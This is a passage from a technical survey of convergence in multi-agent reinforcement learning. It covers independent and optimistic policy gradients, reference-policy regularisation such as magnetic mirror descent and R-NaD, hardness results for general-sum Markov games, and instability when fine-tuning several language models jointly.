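*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) gives the first finite-sample convergence result for independent policy gradients in zero-sum Markov games, with one player learning more slowly than the other. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards, but not the opponent's actions. For a target error ε, the step sizes are proportional to ε^10.5 for the slow player and ε^6 for the fast one. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the fast player's steps are about 30,000 times larger. The proof needs this separation because players with equal step sizes can cycle even in one-step games.

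The theorem covers only the slow player. On average over training, the slow player's policies do nearly as well against a worst-case opponent as any policy could, so a randomly chosen one is probably good, but the theorem doesn't establish that the final one is. In matching pennies, if player 2's steps are 100 times larger than player 1's and both are small, player 2 ends up swinging between always heads and always tails, while player 1 stays within about 0.05 of equilibrium. Player 1 can then barely be exploited, but player 2 is as exploitable as possible at the extremes of each swing.

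A developer who needs both sides can run the procedure twice with the roles reversed. The players must also agree in advance on who learns slowly, so Daskalakis and colleagues do not count the method as fully independent.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods keep the learning speeds equal and change the gradient. Each player steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which extrapolates the opponent's latest movement. In matching pennies this gives

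x ← x + 4η(2y − y_prev)  and  y ← y − 4η(2x − x_prev)

For η below ⅛, each step eventually multiplies the squared distance by (1 + √(1 − 64η²))/2, or roughly 1 − 16η². With η = 0.05, the squared distance then shrinks by about 4% per step instead of growing by 4%.

The optimistic gradient method has a last-iterate guarantee for every one-step zero-sum game. The duality gap falls like 1/√T, with constants that depend only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. Optimistic multiplicative weights has no such guarantee, even for two-by-two games. Cai and colleagues proved this with a game in which one player's equilibrium strategy is to choose its first action with probability 1/(1 + δ), for a small δ. Early in training that action does well, and the algorithm accumulates a large total in its favour. When the opponent adapts, the total shrinks so slowly that the players overshoot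 the equilibrium, and the duality gap is still a constant after 1/δ rounds. Gradient methods avoid this because old rewards stop influencing them sooner.

The difference may matter for neural networks, because natural policy gradient is closely related to multiplicative weights. In Cai and colleagues' simulations, the probability of the neglected action could fall below e⁻⁵⁰. Their algorithm recovered because it received the payoff of every action. An agent that learns only from the actions it samples would effectively never try that action again.

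Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether the last iterate of extragradient, a close relative of the optimistic method, converges in games with many steps. It did converge in their experiments on randomly generated games, but the condition that proofs normally rely on fails even in a game that repeats a single state until it stops.

Sampled rewards also make last-iterate convergence harder to obtain. In matching pennies, heads and tails differ in value to player 1 by 4y, where y is player 2's probability of heads minus 1/2. As player 2 approaches equilibrium, this difference vanishes, but each sampled reward is still 1 or −1, so player 1 learns less from each round. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) used this effect to prove that if players see only their own sampled payoffs, no independent method can guarantee that the root-mean-square gap of the last iterate falls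 faster than T^(−1/4) over T rounds, compared with T^(−1/2) for averages. At these rates, cutting the gap to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds for the last iterate, but 100 times as many for the average. Players that also observe each other's actions can recover the faster rate, as *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) proves. Language models usually see their opponent's text, but a standard policy-gradient update doesn't use it to estimate the payoff of each pair of actions.

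### Pulling each policy towards a reference

Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In matching pennies, suppose that player 1 loses (τ/2)(x − x₀)² and player 2 loses (τ/2)(y − y₀)², where x₀ and y₀ are their references and τ is the strength of the pull. If both references are at the equilibrium, the updates become

x ← (1 − ητ)x + 4ηy  and  y ← (1 − ητ)y − 4ηx

and each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ητ)² + 16η². This is below 1 whenever η is less than 2τ/(τ² + 16). With τ = 4 and η = 0.05 the factor is 0.68, so the spiral now contracts quickly.

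If the references are somewhere else, the players contract at the same rate towards a different point. Let player 1's reference be x₀ = 0.3, player 2's be y₀ = 0, and τ be 4. At rest, both slopes are zero:

4y − 4(x − 0.3) = 0  and  −4x − 4y = 0

The solution is x = 0.15 and y = −0.15. Player 1 shows heads 65% of the time and player 2 shows heads 35% of the time. The exploitability of this pair in the original game is 0.6, exactly the same as that of the two references. Training has settled, but not at an equilibrium of the reward. A weaker pull reduces the bias and slows convergence:

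| Strength τ | Resting point (x, y) | Exploitability | Steps to halve the distance, at the best step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15, −0.15 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.018, −0.071 | 0.18 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002, −0.0075 | 0.015 | about 2,200 |

With the usual penalties, the resting point is what economists call a quantal response equilibrium. Each player chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(q(a)/α), where q(a) is the action's expected payoff against the opponent's policy and α is a temperature. Better actions are more likely, but every action keeps some probability. This policy maximises expected payoff plus α times entropy, a measure of randomness. Rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalising divergence from the uniform policy. If the penalty is for divergence from a general reference policy ρ, the probabilities are proportional to ρ(a)·exp(q(a)/α).

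*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) introduced magnetic mirror descent, which has this form. Each update maximises expected payoff minus penalties for diverging from the reference, called the magnet, and from the current policy. If the step size η is at most α/L², where L measures how strongly one player's policy affects the other's gradient, the last iterate converges geometrically to the regularised equilibrium. Each step divides a measure of the remaining distance by at least 1 + ηα.

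With a fixed magnet, exploitability generally levels off above zero, at a height that depends partly on the magnet. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) proves that if the magnet's exploitability is ε, payoffs are at most 1 in size and the penalty has weight w, the regularised equilibrium has exploitability of at most ε + √(4ε/w). For ε = 0.01 and w = 1, this is 0.21. The bound is loose, and it grows as w shrinks even though the true bias vanishes, but it shows that a nearly unexploitable magnet adds little exploitability.

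Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) extended the theory to policy gradients in games with hidden information in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. They proved that at least one iterate comes close to a regularised equilibrium. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites related results in which the time needed to converge is polynomial in the number of states. Such a bound is of little use for language models, because their states are texts, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

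### Moving the reference

Lowering the temperature during training, or moving the reference along with the policy, can remove the bias. Perolat and colleagues proved that repeatedly resetting the reference works. Their method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. In the example above, the first solution is (0.15, −0.15). Using it as the reference moves the resting point to (0, −0.15), and the next reset moves it to (−0.075, −0.075). Each reset halves the squared distance from the true equilibrium. DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used R-NaD at scale and reached the top three on an online platform for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

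*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) tested a reference that moves continuously. The method takes an optimistic step and then moves the policy a fixed fraction of the way towards its running average. When the policy stops changing, the average catches up and the pull disappears, so any resting point that gives every action a positive probability is a Nash equilibrium.

Savcı compared the methods on Kuhn and Leduc, two simplified poker games that are small enough for exact exploitability calculations. All methods used their default settings:

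| Method | Reference | Kuhn | Leduc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARIP | Running average | 0.076 | 0.074 |
| R-NaD | Periodic snapshot | 0.301 | 0.227 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Fixed | 0.538 | 0.552 |
| Unregularised self-play | None | 0.373 | 0.741 |

These figures measure the average policy over training, so they are not evidence about the final policy. Averaging may also explain why a fixed reference did worse on Kuhn poker than no reference, since it can cancel out cycles but not the constant bias a fixed reference adds.

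Savcı measured the exploitability of the last iterate in one-step games. On a random ten-by-ten game, it was 0.003 for GARIP, 0.094 for R-NaD and 0.121 for magnetic mirror descent. On rock-paper-scissors, magnetic mirror descent reached zero because its uniform reference is also the game's equilibrium. Tests on symmetric games like this one therefore can't detect the bias toward the reference.

GARIP's advantage in these comparisons comes largely from its default settings. Savcı found that once both methods are tuned, GARIP only ties R-NaD on one-step games and on the Coin Game, a small grid game. He did not tune R-NaD separately for the poker comparison and expects that doing so would close much of the gap. His sweep of settings on Leduc casts some doubt on this, since 64% of GARIP configurations got below 0.1 and no R-NaD configuration did. However, the sweep used a fixed reset schedule,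 which is simpler than the one DeepNash used.

Both methods fail when the reference lags too far behind the policy. On the Coin Game, resetting the reference every 200 updates produced an easily exploited policy in 10 of 40 runs, while a running average with the same mean lag produced none. Across all the settings tested, however, the two methods' failure rates were statistically indistinguishable. The convergence proof for GARIP is only local. In larger one-step games, a strong pull can make the policy and its average agree too early, at a point that isn't an equilibrium.

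### Policy gradients in larger games

Until recently, researchers widely assumed that ordinary policy gradients were unsuitable for imperfect-information games, in which players lack some information or move simultaneously. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in about 7,000 training runs in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote code to compute exact exploitability in five games with 6 to 27 million distinguishable situations each, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. Four specialised algorithms, including R-NaD, did not outperform PPO, the related method PPG, or magnetic mirror descent.

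The successful policy gradient methods were still regularised. Rudolph and colleagues started their tuning from the entropy bonus that had worked for magnetic mirror descent, a larger bonus than is usual in single-agent training. PPO may have looked poor in earlier comparisons because the bonus was too small. They caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each rival approach, and that exploitability was still falling when training stopped at 10 million steps.

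An entropy bonus pushes a policy towards playing all actions equally, including useless ones. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (*EMAgnet*, 2026) measured the harm by making players navigate a small grid to carry out each move, so that most sequences of steps forfeit the game. They compared tuned versions of PPO with a declining entropy bonus and PPO with a pull towards a moving average of its own weights. On the grid version of Goofspiel, a card-bidding game, the better of two entropy schedules reached an exploitability of 0.429, and the moving-average method reached 0.280. Without the grid, the figures were 0.031 and 0.015.

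The averaged network did better still on the grid version, at 0.105. It was also less exploitable than the last iterate in several of the other games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, also found the averaged weights consistently stronger. Their agent learned a real-time strategy game with hidden information by plain policy-gradient self-play, in seven days on four graphics processors, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those scores show that the agent is very strong against people, but they don't measure exploitability, because a trained adversary might find weaknesses that people miss.

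In some zero-sum games, self-play needs no regularisation. Savcı trained a new opponent against each finished policy and recorded how often the opponent won. On Connect Four, the opponent won 79% of the time against unregularised self-play and 43% against GARIP. On Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, it won 25% of the time against unregularised self-play and 43% against GARIP. Unregularised self-play had improved steadily on Animal Shogi instead of cycling, so GARIP's regularisation only held it back.

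### The divergence penalty in language model training

The penalty that keeps a fine-tuned language model close to its starting model has the same form as the term in magnetic mirror descent that pulls a policy toward a reference policy. In fine-tuning, the reference is the starting model, which is fixed and non-uniform. No theorem cited here covers two large networks trained on sampled text, so what follows is an inference from the simpler cases.

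When two models with opposed rewards train against each other, the penalty should reduce cycling, but it should also make them settle away from the equilibrium of the task reward. Suppose that equilibrium requires a model to mix evenly between two openings, and the starting model prefers the first by 99 to 1. At the regularised equilibrium with penalty weight β, the model mixes evenly only if the second opening earns β·ln 99, or about 4.6β, more than the first. For β = 0.05, that is a difference of 0.23 in expected reward. But both openings earn the same at an equilibrium of the task reward, so the trained models must settle somewhere else. Their exploitability on the task reward should therefore measure above zero even after perfect convergence.

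A starting model is probably a better reference than the uniform policy, because it gives almost no probability to the nonsense that makes up most possible texts. Setting the penalty coefficient β to zero removes both the bias toward the reference and the damping. The damping is a known protection against cycling when rewards are opposed, but it matters little for this purpose when the agents share a reward. Developers could instead reset the reference to the current model from time to time, as R-NaD does. However, the penalty would then no longer keep the model near its original behaviour, which is often its purpose.

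## What can be guaranteed when rewards partly conflict?

When agents' rewards partly conflict, theorists know of no practical learning rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. For one-step games, they can guarantee that average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, but that condition is weak enough to allow plainly wasteful behaviour. In games with many steps, independent learners can't always reach even a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently, under standard assumptions about computation. Policy gradient methods converge to some equilibria if they start close enough, but move away from others even when they start nearby.

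### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose that agents play a one-step game T times, and let πᵗ be their joint policy in round t. As in zero-sum games, agent i's average regret compares its rewards with those of its best fixed action:

Rᵢ = max over a of (1/T) Σₜ [ uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(πᵗ) ]

Suppose we store the joint policy from every round and draw one at random. Agent i's expected reward from this lottery is its average reward over training. If it instead commits to action a before the draw, its expected reward is the average of uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢᵗ) over all rounds. The most it can gain by committing is its regret Rᵢ. If every agent's regret goes to zero, the lottery approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by committing to an action before the draw. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and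 Kakade, 2023) calls this a foundational result. It holds for any number of agents and any rewards, and rules such as multiplicative weights drive an agent's regret to zero however the other agents behave.

A variant of the format-matching game shows how weak the condition is. A match still earns each agent 1, but each agent also chooses between tidy and sloppy work, and sloppy work reduces its own reward by 0.4. If both always work sloppily and switch formats together, using numbered steps in odd rounds and code in even rounds, each earns 0.6 per round. An agent that committed to tidy numbered steps would match only half the time and earn 0.5 on average. Neither agent can gain by committing to a fixed choice, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though either could earn 0.4 more in every round by working tidily while still switching formats.

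Multiplicative weights would abandon the sloppy actions, because their accumulated reward falls 0.4 further behind with each round. The theorem can't rule these actions out, however, because it assumes only that the learners' regret vanishes. A stricter condition, correlated equilibrium, does exclude the sloppy outcome. It requires that no agent can gain by a substitution such as "whenever I would do sloppy numbered steps, do tidy ones". Agents approach it if their swap regret, the gain from the best such substitutions, vanishes.

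Neither condition helps a designer who wants mutual contribution in the contribute-or-hold-back game. Its coarse correlated equilibria have totals from about 4.7 to 8, and in them both agents contribute in at most a third of rounds, so agents whose regret vanishes can't sustain the total of 10.

### A cycle that never settles

Lloyd Shapley's three-action game from 1964 is the classic case in which learners have vanishing regret but don't converge. The first number in each cell is the first agent's reward.

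| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First plays 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **First plays 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The first agent is rewarded for matching the second agent's number, and the second is rewarded for choosing the number one above the first's (with 1 following 3). In the only Nash equilibrium, both agents choose each number with equal probability, and each has an expected reward of one third.

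Suppose both agents use fictitious play, meaning that each best-responds to the other's average past behaviour. If both start with action 1, the second agent moves to 2, the first follows, the second moves to 3, and so on around the six cells where one agent wins. Each move takes longer than the last because recent play has to outweigh a growing history. In the long run, each stay in a cell lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and each lap takes about ten times as long as the previous lap. The share of rounds in which an agent has played any given action keeps swinging between roughly 13% and 59%. Neither the policies nor the averages converge, whereas in the zero-sum games of the previous section the averages converged even when the policies cycled.

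Both agents' average regret still goes to zero, so the lottery over past rounds approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The agents also do better in the cycle than at the equilibrium, because one of them wins in each round. Their combined reward is therefore 1 per round, compared with an expected two thirds at the equilibrium.

### Learners that can't see each other's rewards

Replacing fictitious play with a better rule may not secure convergence, because Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no rule in a large class converges in general. They studied uncoupled rules, in which an agent may use everyone's current policies and its own reward function, but not the other agents' reward functions. Independent learning fits this description. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates the theorem: for some families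 of games with a single Nash equilibrium each, no uncoupled rule converges to the equilibrium in every game. The theorem applies to deterministic rules that run in continuous time and vary smoothly with the policies, and it rules out only convergence in which small displacements from equilibrium die out exponentially.

The proof uses games with three agents in which each agent's equilibrium policy depends on a number in another agent's reward function.

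1. Agent 1 can't see the number that fixes its own equilibrium policy. If that number changes, the equilibrium moves to a different policy for agent 1, while its own rewards and the others' policies stay the same.
2. Agent 1 must stand still at each of these policies, because each belongs to the equilibrium of some game that looks the same to it.
3. Near the equilibrium, then, a small change in agent 1's own policy doesn't alter its direction of movement, so nothing in its own rule pulls it back. The same is true of agents 2 and 3.
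4. The rates at which small displacements grow or shrink therefore sum to zero. They can't all be negative, as firm convergence would require.

A shared reward avoids the problem, since an agent that knows its own reward function then knows everyone's. Randomness can avoid it too, and Hart and Mas-Colell later found an uncoupled rule with random moves that almost certainly converges to an approximate equilibrium. But *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, at some fixed level of accuracy, the number of rounds every uncoupled rule needs grows exponentially with the number of agents, even if each agent has only two actions.

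### Learners that can see everything

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, removed the limit on information. Their rules may use every agent's reward function, as long as the next joint policy depends continuously on the current one, with no randomness or memory. They still found a game in which every such rule fails, a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided loop. If a rule drew all joint policies to the loop in a stable way, the loop and the space of joint policies would have to match in a certain topological sense. They don't, because only the loop has a hole, so some starting points must lead elsewhere.

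The result is limited by its choice of game and its definition of convergence. The game is degenerate, meaning its loop of equilibria depends on exact numerical coincidences that almost no games have. The definition of convergence is also strong. The rule "pick one equilibrium and go straight to it" reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in every game, but it fails the definition because agents near one point on the loop can leave for another. Milionis and colleagues also have a result for approximate equilibria that doesn't depend on degeneracy. It covers a set of games with positive measure, so a randomly drawn game could belong to it. In these games, with payoffs between 0 and 1, no rule of this type converges in the same strong sense to the equilibria with an error of up to about 0.09.

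Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the real obstacle is computational. They describe two families of learning rules that converge in every non-degenerate game. The first moves agents straight towards an equilibrium. The second divides the space of policies into regions, steers agents towards an equilibrium in each, and smooths the transitions at the borders. Both require the equilibria to be known beforehand, which defeats the purpose of learning them.

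The proof that the first family is intractable uses one step of the rule to get a line that passes through an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show how to find any equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time, so if computing a step took only polynomial time, finding an equilibrium would too. Computer scientists doubt that this is possible, because finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, and they know no polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in that class.

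It is still unknown whether every convergent rule has this defect. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if some rule converges in every game and each of its steps can be computed efficiently, then every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. Unless PPAD is that easy, the conjecture would rule out even rules that take exponentially many steps to converge. They proved a weaker version for rules with an easily computed measure of progress. They also showed that the usual proof method, which treats the rule as a black box and queries it at chosen points, is unlikely to settle the general case.

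### Games with several steps

In principle, the one-step theorem also covers Markov games if each complete policy counts as one action, but an agent would then have far too many policies to compare. With two actions in each of 100 states, it has about 10³⁰ deterministic policies.

Minimising regret separately in each state takes less computation, but it doesn't give the same guarantee. A different policy would visit different states, so an agent has to weight its regret in each state by how often that policy would get there. The weights depend on the other agents' policies, which keep changing during training, and the agent can't observe them.

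Foster and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm gives every agent vanishing regret when all the agents run it, even if a central program controls them all. Roughly, their proof converts a one-step game into a Markov game in which the agents play it repeatedly. Suppose training produced a fairly short list of joint policies with low regret. A deviating agent could watch the first rounds, work out which policy its opponent was following, and best-respond from then on. Because regret is low, this deviation gains little, so the agents must already be playing close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game in some round. An approximate equilibrium could then be read off the list, but computing one is hard. The argument relies on deviations that react to the history of play, which are natural for a language model that reads the whole transcript.

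*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) adapts this proof to games in which later rewards count for less. It also reviews a result by Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang that finding a coarse correlated equilibrium made up of stationary policies, which act the same way whenever a state recurs, is as hard as any problem in PPAD.

| Result | Setting | What no algorithm can do | Assumption |
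|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | 2 agents, known game, policies that use only the current state | Reach vanishing regret in polynomial time | PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm |
| Foster and colleagues | 3 agents, known game, any policies | The same | PPAD has no randomised polynomial-time algorithm |
| Foster and colleagues | m agents, unknown game, any policies | Reach vanishing regret without a number of episodes exponential in m | None |
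| Yorulmaz and colleagues | 2 agents, discounted game | Find, in polynomial time, a short list of policies that forms a very accurate coarse correlated equilibrium | The hardest problems in PPAD take exponential time |

Yorulmaz and colleagues also give an algorithm that works without communication or shared randomness. Each agent learns slowly in the early steps of the game and faster in the later ones, so the situations that arise late in an episode change gradually. After T episodes of an H-step game, the most any agent could gain by committing to another policy is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). Halving this potential gain takes about 5 times as many episodes in a two-step game, 40 times as many in a five-step game, and 1,300 times as many in a ten-step game. This guarantee assumes agents know the exact value of every action. If they learn from sampled play, the algorithm needs more episodes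 and every state must come up often enough.

In a discounted game, rewards far in the future hardly matter, so the algorithm can ignore them. The number of episodes it needs then grows more slowly than exponentially as the target gap shrinks. But with a discount factor of 0.9 and a target gap of 0.1, the algorithm has to consider 51 steps, and the formula still gives more than 10⁶⁶ episodes. Yorulmaz and colleagues acknowledge a gap between what their algorithm achieves and what their hardness theorem rules out.

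Limiting the deviations makes the problem easier. In *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*, Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022) compared each agent only with policies that react to the current state. They reported a decentralised algorithm whose average swap regret falls as T^(−1/4) when agents know the exact value of every action, and as T^(−1/9) when they learn from experience. The 2022 text presents these rates for Markov games in general, but Yorulmaz and colleagues, citing a 2025 version, describe the guarantee as limited to games in which agents don't affect each other's state transitions.

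### V-learning and shared randomness

V-learning avoids the hardness results by changing what the agents have to produce. Each agent trains independently for T episodes, and a second stage then turns the record of training into a joint policy. Erez and colleagues report that this policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium with an error of order 1/√T, which doesn't grow with the number of agents.

To play this joint policy, the agents need a shared source of random bits so that they all draw the same random index into their training histories. In the format-matching example, the sloppy planner and solver each earn 0.6 if they replay the same past round, because their formats always match. If they draw rounds separately, the formats match only half the time and each earns 0.1.

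A developer who runs both models can easily give them a common random seed, but different organisations would have to agree on one. Either way, the agents need their training histories to play, and the stored policy grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The policies from the independent stage can't replace this stored policy, because Foster and colleagues' theorem implies that, if PPAD problems are hard, those policies can't guarantee every agent vanishing regret.

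### Starting close to an equilibrium

Ordinary policy gradients have convergence guarantees for some equilibria when agents start nearby. In *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) call an equilibrium stable if, from every nearby joint policy, the agents' combined gradients point at least partly back towards it. They proved that agents starting close enough to a stable equilibrium converge to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if the steps are small enough and shrink at a suitable rate. The theorem applies to the policies themselves rather than their average, and allows for noisy gradients estimated from sampled episodes.

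The speed of convergence depends on the equilibrium. If the pull towards it grows in proportion to the distance, and agents estimate gradients from their total reward in each episode, halving the distance takes about 16 times as many episodes. If the equilibrium is strict, meaning any agent would lose by changing its policy alone, a slightly modified method reaches it exactly after a finite number of updates.

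For the planner and solver, the intended equilibrium is strict and therefore attracts nearby policies. The boilerplate equilibria lie on a continuous line, so they aren't stable in this sense and the theorem doesn't cover them. In the contribute-or-hold-back game, the two lopsided equilibria are strict. Mutual contribution isn't an equilibrium, so agents that start near it aren't guaranteed to stay there.

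Giannou and colleagues explain that the guarantee cannot be extended to all starting points in all games because there may be several equilibria, or cycles that attract nearby policies. Sampling noise can also push agents out of an equilibrium's neighbourhood, however close they start. Giannou and colleagues assume tabular policies in their proofs and leave neural networks to future work.

### Equilibria that repel learners

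Some equilibria aren't stable even without noise. Suppose that agent 1 chooses a number x and earns −x²/2 + 2xy, while agent 2 chooses y and earns −y²/2 + 2xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where each agent is playing its best response. The slopes of their rewards with respect to their own numbers are −x + 2y and −y + 2x. If both numbers drift to 0.1, both slopes are +0.1, because the partner's number raises each slope by more than the agent's own number lowers it. Agents that follow these slopes therefore move further from the equilibrium.

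*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) found the same effect in a standard model from control theory. Several players steer a shared system that evolves linearly, and each minimizes its own quadratic objective. Policy gradient converges to the optimum when there is one player. With two or more, it can come to rest only at Nash equilibria, but some of these are saddle points, which attract policies in some directions and repel them in others. Players that start at random near a saddle point almost surely move away from it, however small their steps.

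To see how common this is, they generated 1,000 random two-player games at each of many parameter settings. Depending on the setting, 0% to 25% of the games had a repelling equilibrium. In two of these games, players that started close to the equilibrium settled into a cycle around it. The time average of their policies didn't converge to the equilibrium either, unlike in matching pennies.

Such a run could look like convergence at first. In one of the two games, at the step size used (0.05), the distance from equilibrium more than halves at every step in the most strongly attracting direction but takes about 66 steps to double in the most strongly repelling direction.

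### Worst cases and particular games

A hardness theorem shows that no efficient method succeeds on every game in a class, which requires only that some of those games be difficult. Foster and colleagues constructed their difficult games to encode the problem of finding equilibria in other games. The proof gives no reason to think that a planner and a solver, or a buyer and a seller, would play one of them.

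Yorulmaz and colleagues' tests illustrate the difference. They ran their algorithm on four small games, including a three-player public-goods game and one in which agents compete for routes. They trained for 1,000 episodes with exact action values and for 500,000 with sampled play. The gap fell in every game under both conditions, although the general bound would be of little practical use for longer games. Mazumdar and colleagues likewise found no repelling equilibria in one range of parameters. And in the prisoner's dilemma, where one action is better whatever the other agent does, even crude learners converge, though to an outcome that both agents like less than mutual cooperation.

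It would be equally unsafe to assume that failures to converge are rare. Milionis and colleagues cite numerical studies in which chaotic learning was typical, and Mazumdar and colleagues found repelling equilibria through random sampling rather than careful construction. To learn whether a particular pair of models will settle, a developer has to examine their rewards or test the trained pair. One test is to disturb both policies slightly, resume training, and see whether they return. Twenty updates could be too few to detect a weakly repelling equilibrium like the one above.

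## Does training several language models at once destabilise learning?

Fine-tuning several language models together can destabilise learning, but only some of the reported failures happen because the other models are also learning. The clearest examples occurred when two models trained in long alternating phases, and when each model relied on its own estimate of future reward. Other failures produce similar training curves but come from sampling noise or from the way GRPO scales its updates. Joint training has usually been stable on short tasks with frequent rewards.

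### How a learning partner causes trouble

An agent's past experience can become misleading when its partner learns. Suppose the planner writes real plans 20% of the time and boilerplate otherwise. A solver is then right 56% of the time if it follows the plan and 60% if it ignores it, so a batch of episodes should favour ignoring the plan. If the planner improves to 50% real plans, following becomes the better choice, at 65%. The old batch still favours ignoring the plan, and a larger batch from the same period would only make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

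An agent's best response also changes as its partner learns. Even with fresh episodes at every step, the solver's best response switches from ignoring the planner to following it as the planner improves. This does no lasting harm when the agents share a reward and take small steps, because under the potential-game theorems both agents' updates increase the same objective. It matters more when steps are large or rewards conflict.

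Sampling noise affects a model trained alone just as much. If a solver is right 60% of the time, its accuracy over eight answers has a standard error of 17 percentage points, far more than the four points that separate following from ignoring in the first case. More fresh episodes reduce this noise but don't stop the partner from changing. A developer can tell the two causes apart by freezing the partner. If training is still erratic, the partner's learning isn't the cause.

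Many methods collect new episodes for each update, which limits how old the data can get. The data still go out of date if a team updates its agents in turn from a single batch. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated a worst-case penalty for this practice in *TeamTR*. They cap how far each update can move an agent's policy, using a measure of divergence δ. One agent's update then changes the conversations the next agent faces by an amount of order √δ. By the third agent's turn, the batch is out of date by two such changes, and so on. For n agents, the total penalty is proportional to n(n + 1)/2, but only to n if the team collects new episodes after each update. A team of ten agents would therefore incur 55 units of penalty with a single batch and 10 with new episodes after each update.

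These penalties are allowances subtracted from a guaranteed improvement, not measured losses, and they can exceed any possible gain. With a discount factor of 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the penalty for one agent is 12.7 times the largest possible advantage, but the improvement can't exceed 10 times that advantage. Collecting new episodes after each update did help in experiments on mathematics and logic problems. Xie and colleagues' method beat single-agent and sequential baselines by 7.1% on average.

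Several other methods restrict how agents' partners change during training. *EviDARL* (2026) trains one model to gather evidence from tables and another to reason over it, and freezes each while the other learns. *SAT* (2026) updates agents one at a time and limits the size of each change. *IB-RL* (2026), which trains dialogue agents, sometimes pairs a model with an older version of its partner and updates the two roles at different rates. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a model that directs sub-agents, kept the sub-agents frozen. These designs show that developers expect instability, but not how often it occurs.

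Freezing one agent at a time requires choosing how long each phase lasts. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), which studies control tasks instead of language models, switches the learner every 20,000 time steps. According to the paper, very short phases bring back the moving-target problem, while very long ones let the learner overfit to a frozen partner.

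### Long alternating phases

The alternating run in Wu and colleagues' paper, in which success on household tasks first rose and then collapsed, fits the warning about long phases. The success rates behind their comparison of two Solver versions show how much the same saved harness hurt each one:

| | No harness | Saved harness | Effect of harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier Solver** | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 points |
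| **Later Solver** | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 points |

With the later Solver, adding the harness turned success into failure on 18% of tasks and failure into success on 1%. In the sponge task, for example, a programming error made the harness look up the last action under the wrong name, so it failed to detect that the sponge was already clean and kept sending the Solver back to clean it. The earlier Solver finished the task in 14 turns with the same faulty program, so the error became harmful only after the Solver had changed.

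The later Solver's decline when tested without a harness is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues suggest that the Solver learned worse behaviour by practising under unsuitable harnesses. In one test without a harness, the later Solver cleaned a potato, carried it to the right place and never put it down. Training the Solver for too long is a less likely cause, because Solvers trained with a frozen Engineer or with no harness ended at about 90%. But those runs were not matched to the alternating run phase by phase, so they don't rule this out.

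Updating both models from the same episodes did far less damage. The basic version of this joint training reached 88.5%, about the same as training the Solver alone. Wu and colleagues then tried four additions to it, each by itself:

- Telling each model's critic about the conditions of the collaboration raised success to 92.5%.
- Scaling the critics' targets separately for each role raised it to 91.5%.
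- Reweighting old episodes raised it to 92.0%. If the partner's recorded behaviour has become less likely under its current policy, the episode counts for less, within limits of half and double weight.
- Adding a round in which only the Solver learns, after every two joint rounds, also raised it to 92.0%.

All four additions together reached 97.0%. The reweighting deals directly with out-of-date experience, and the extra Solver rounds give one model time to catch up with the other. The two scored equally, so we can't tell which problem was more serious. The scores move in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 test tasks, so the best and worst single additions would differ by only two tasks.

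### Separate and central critics

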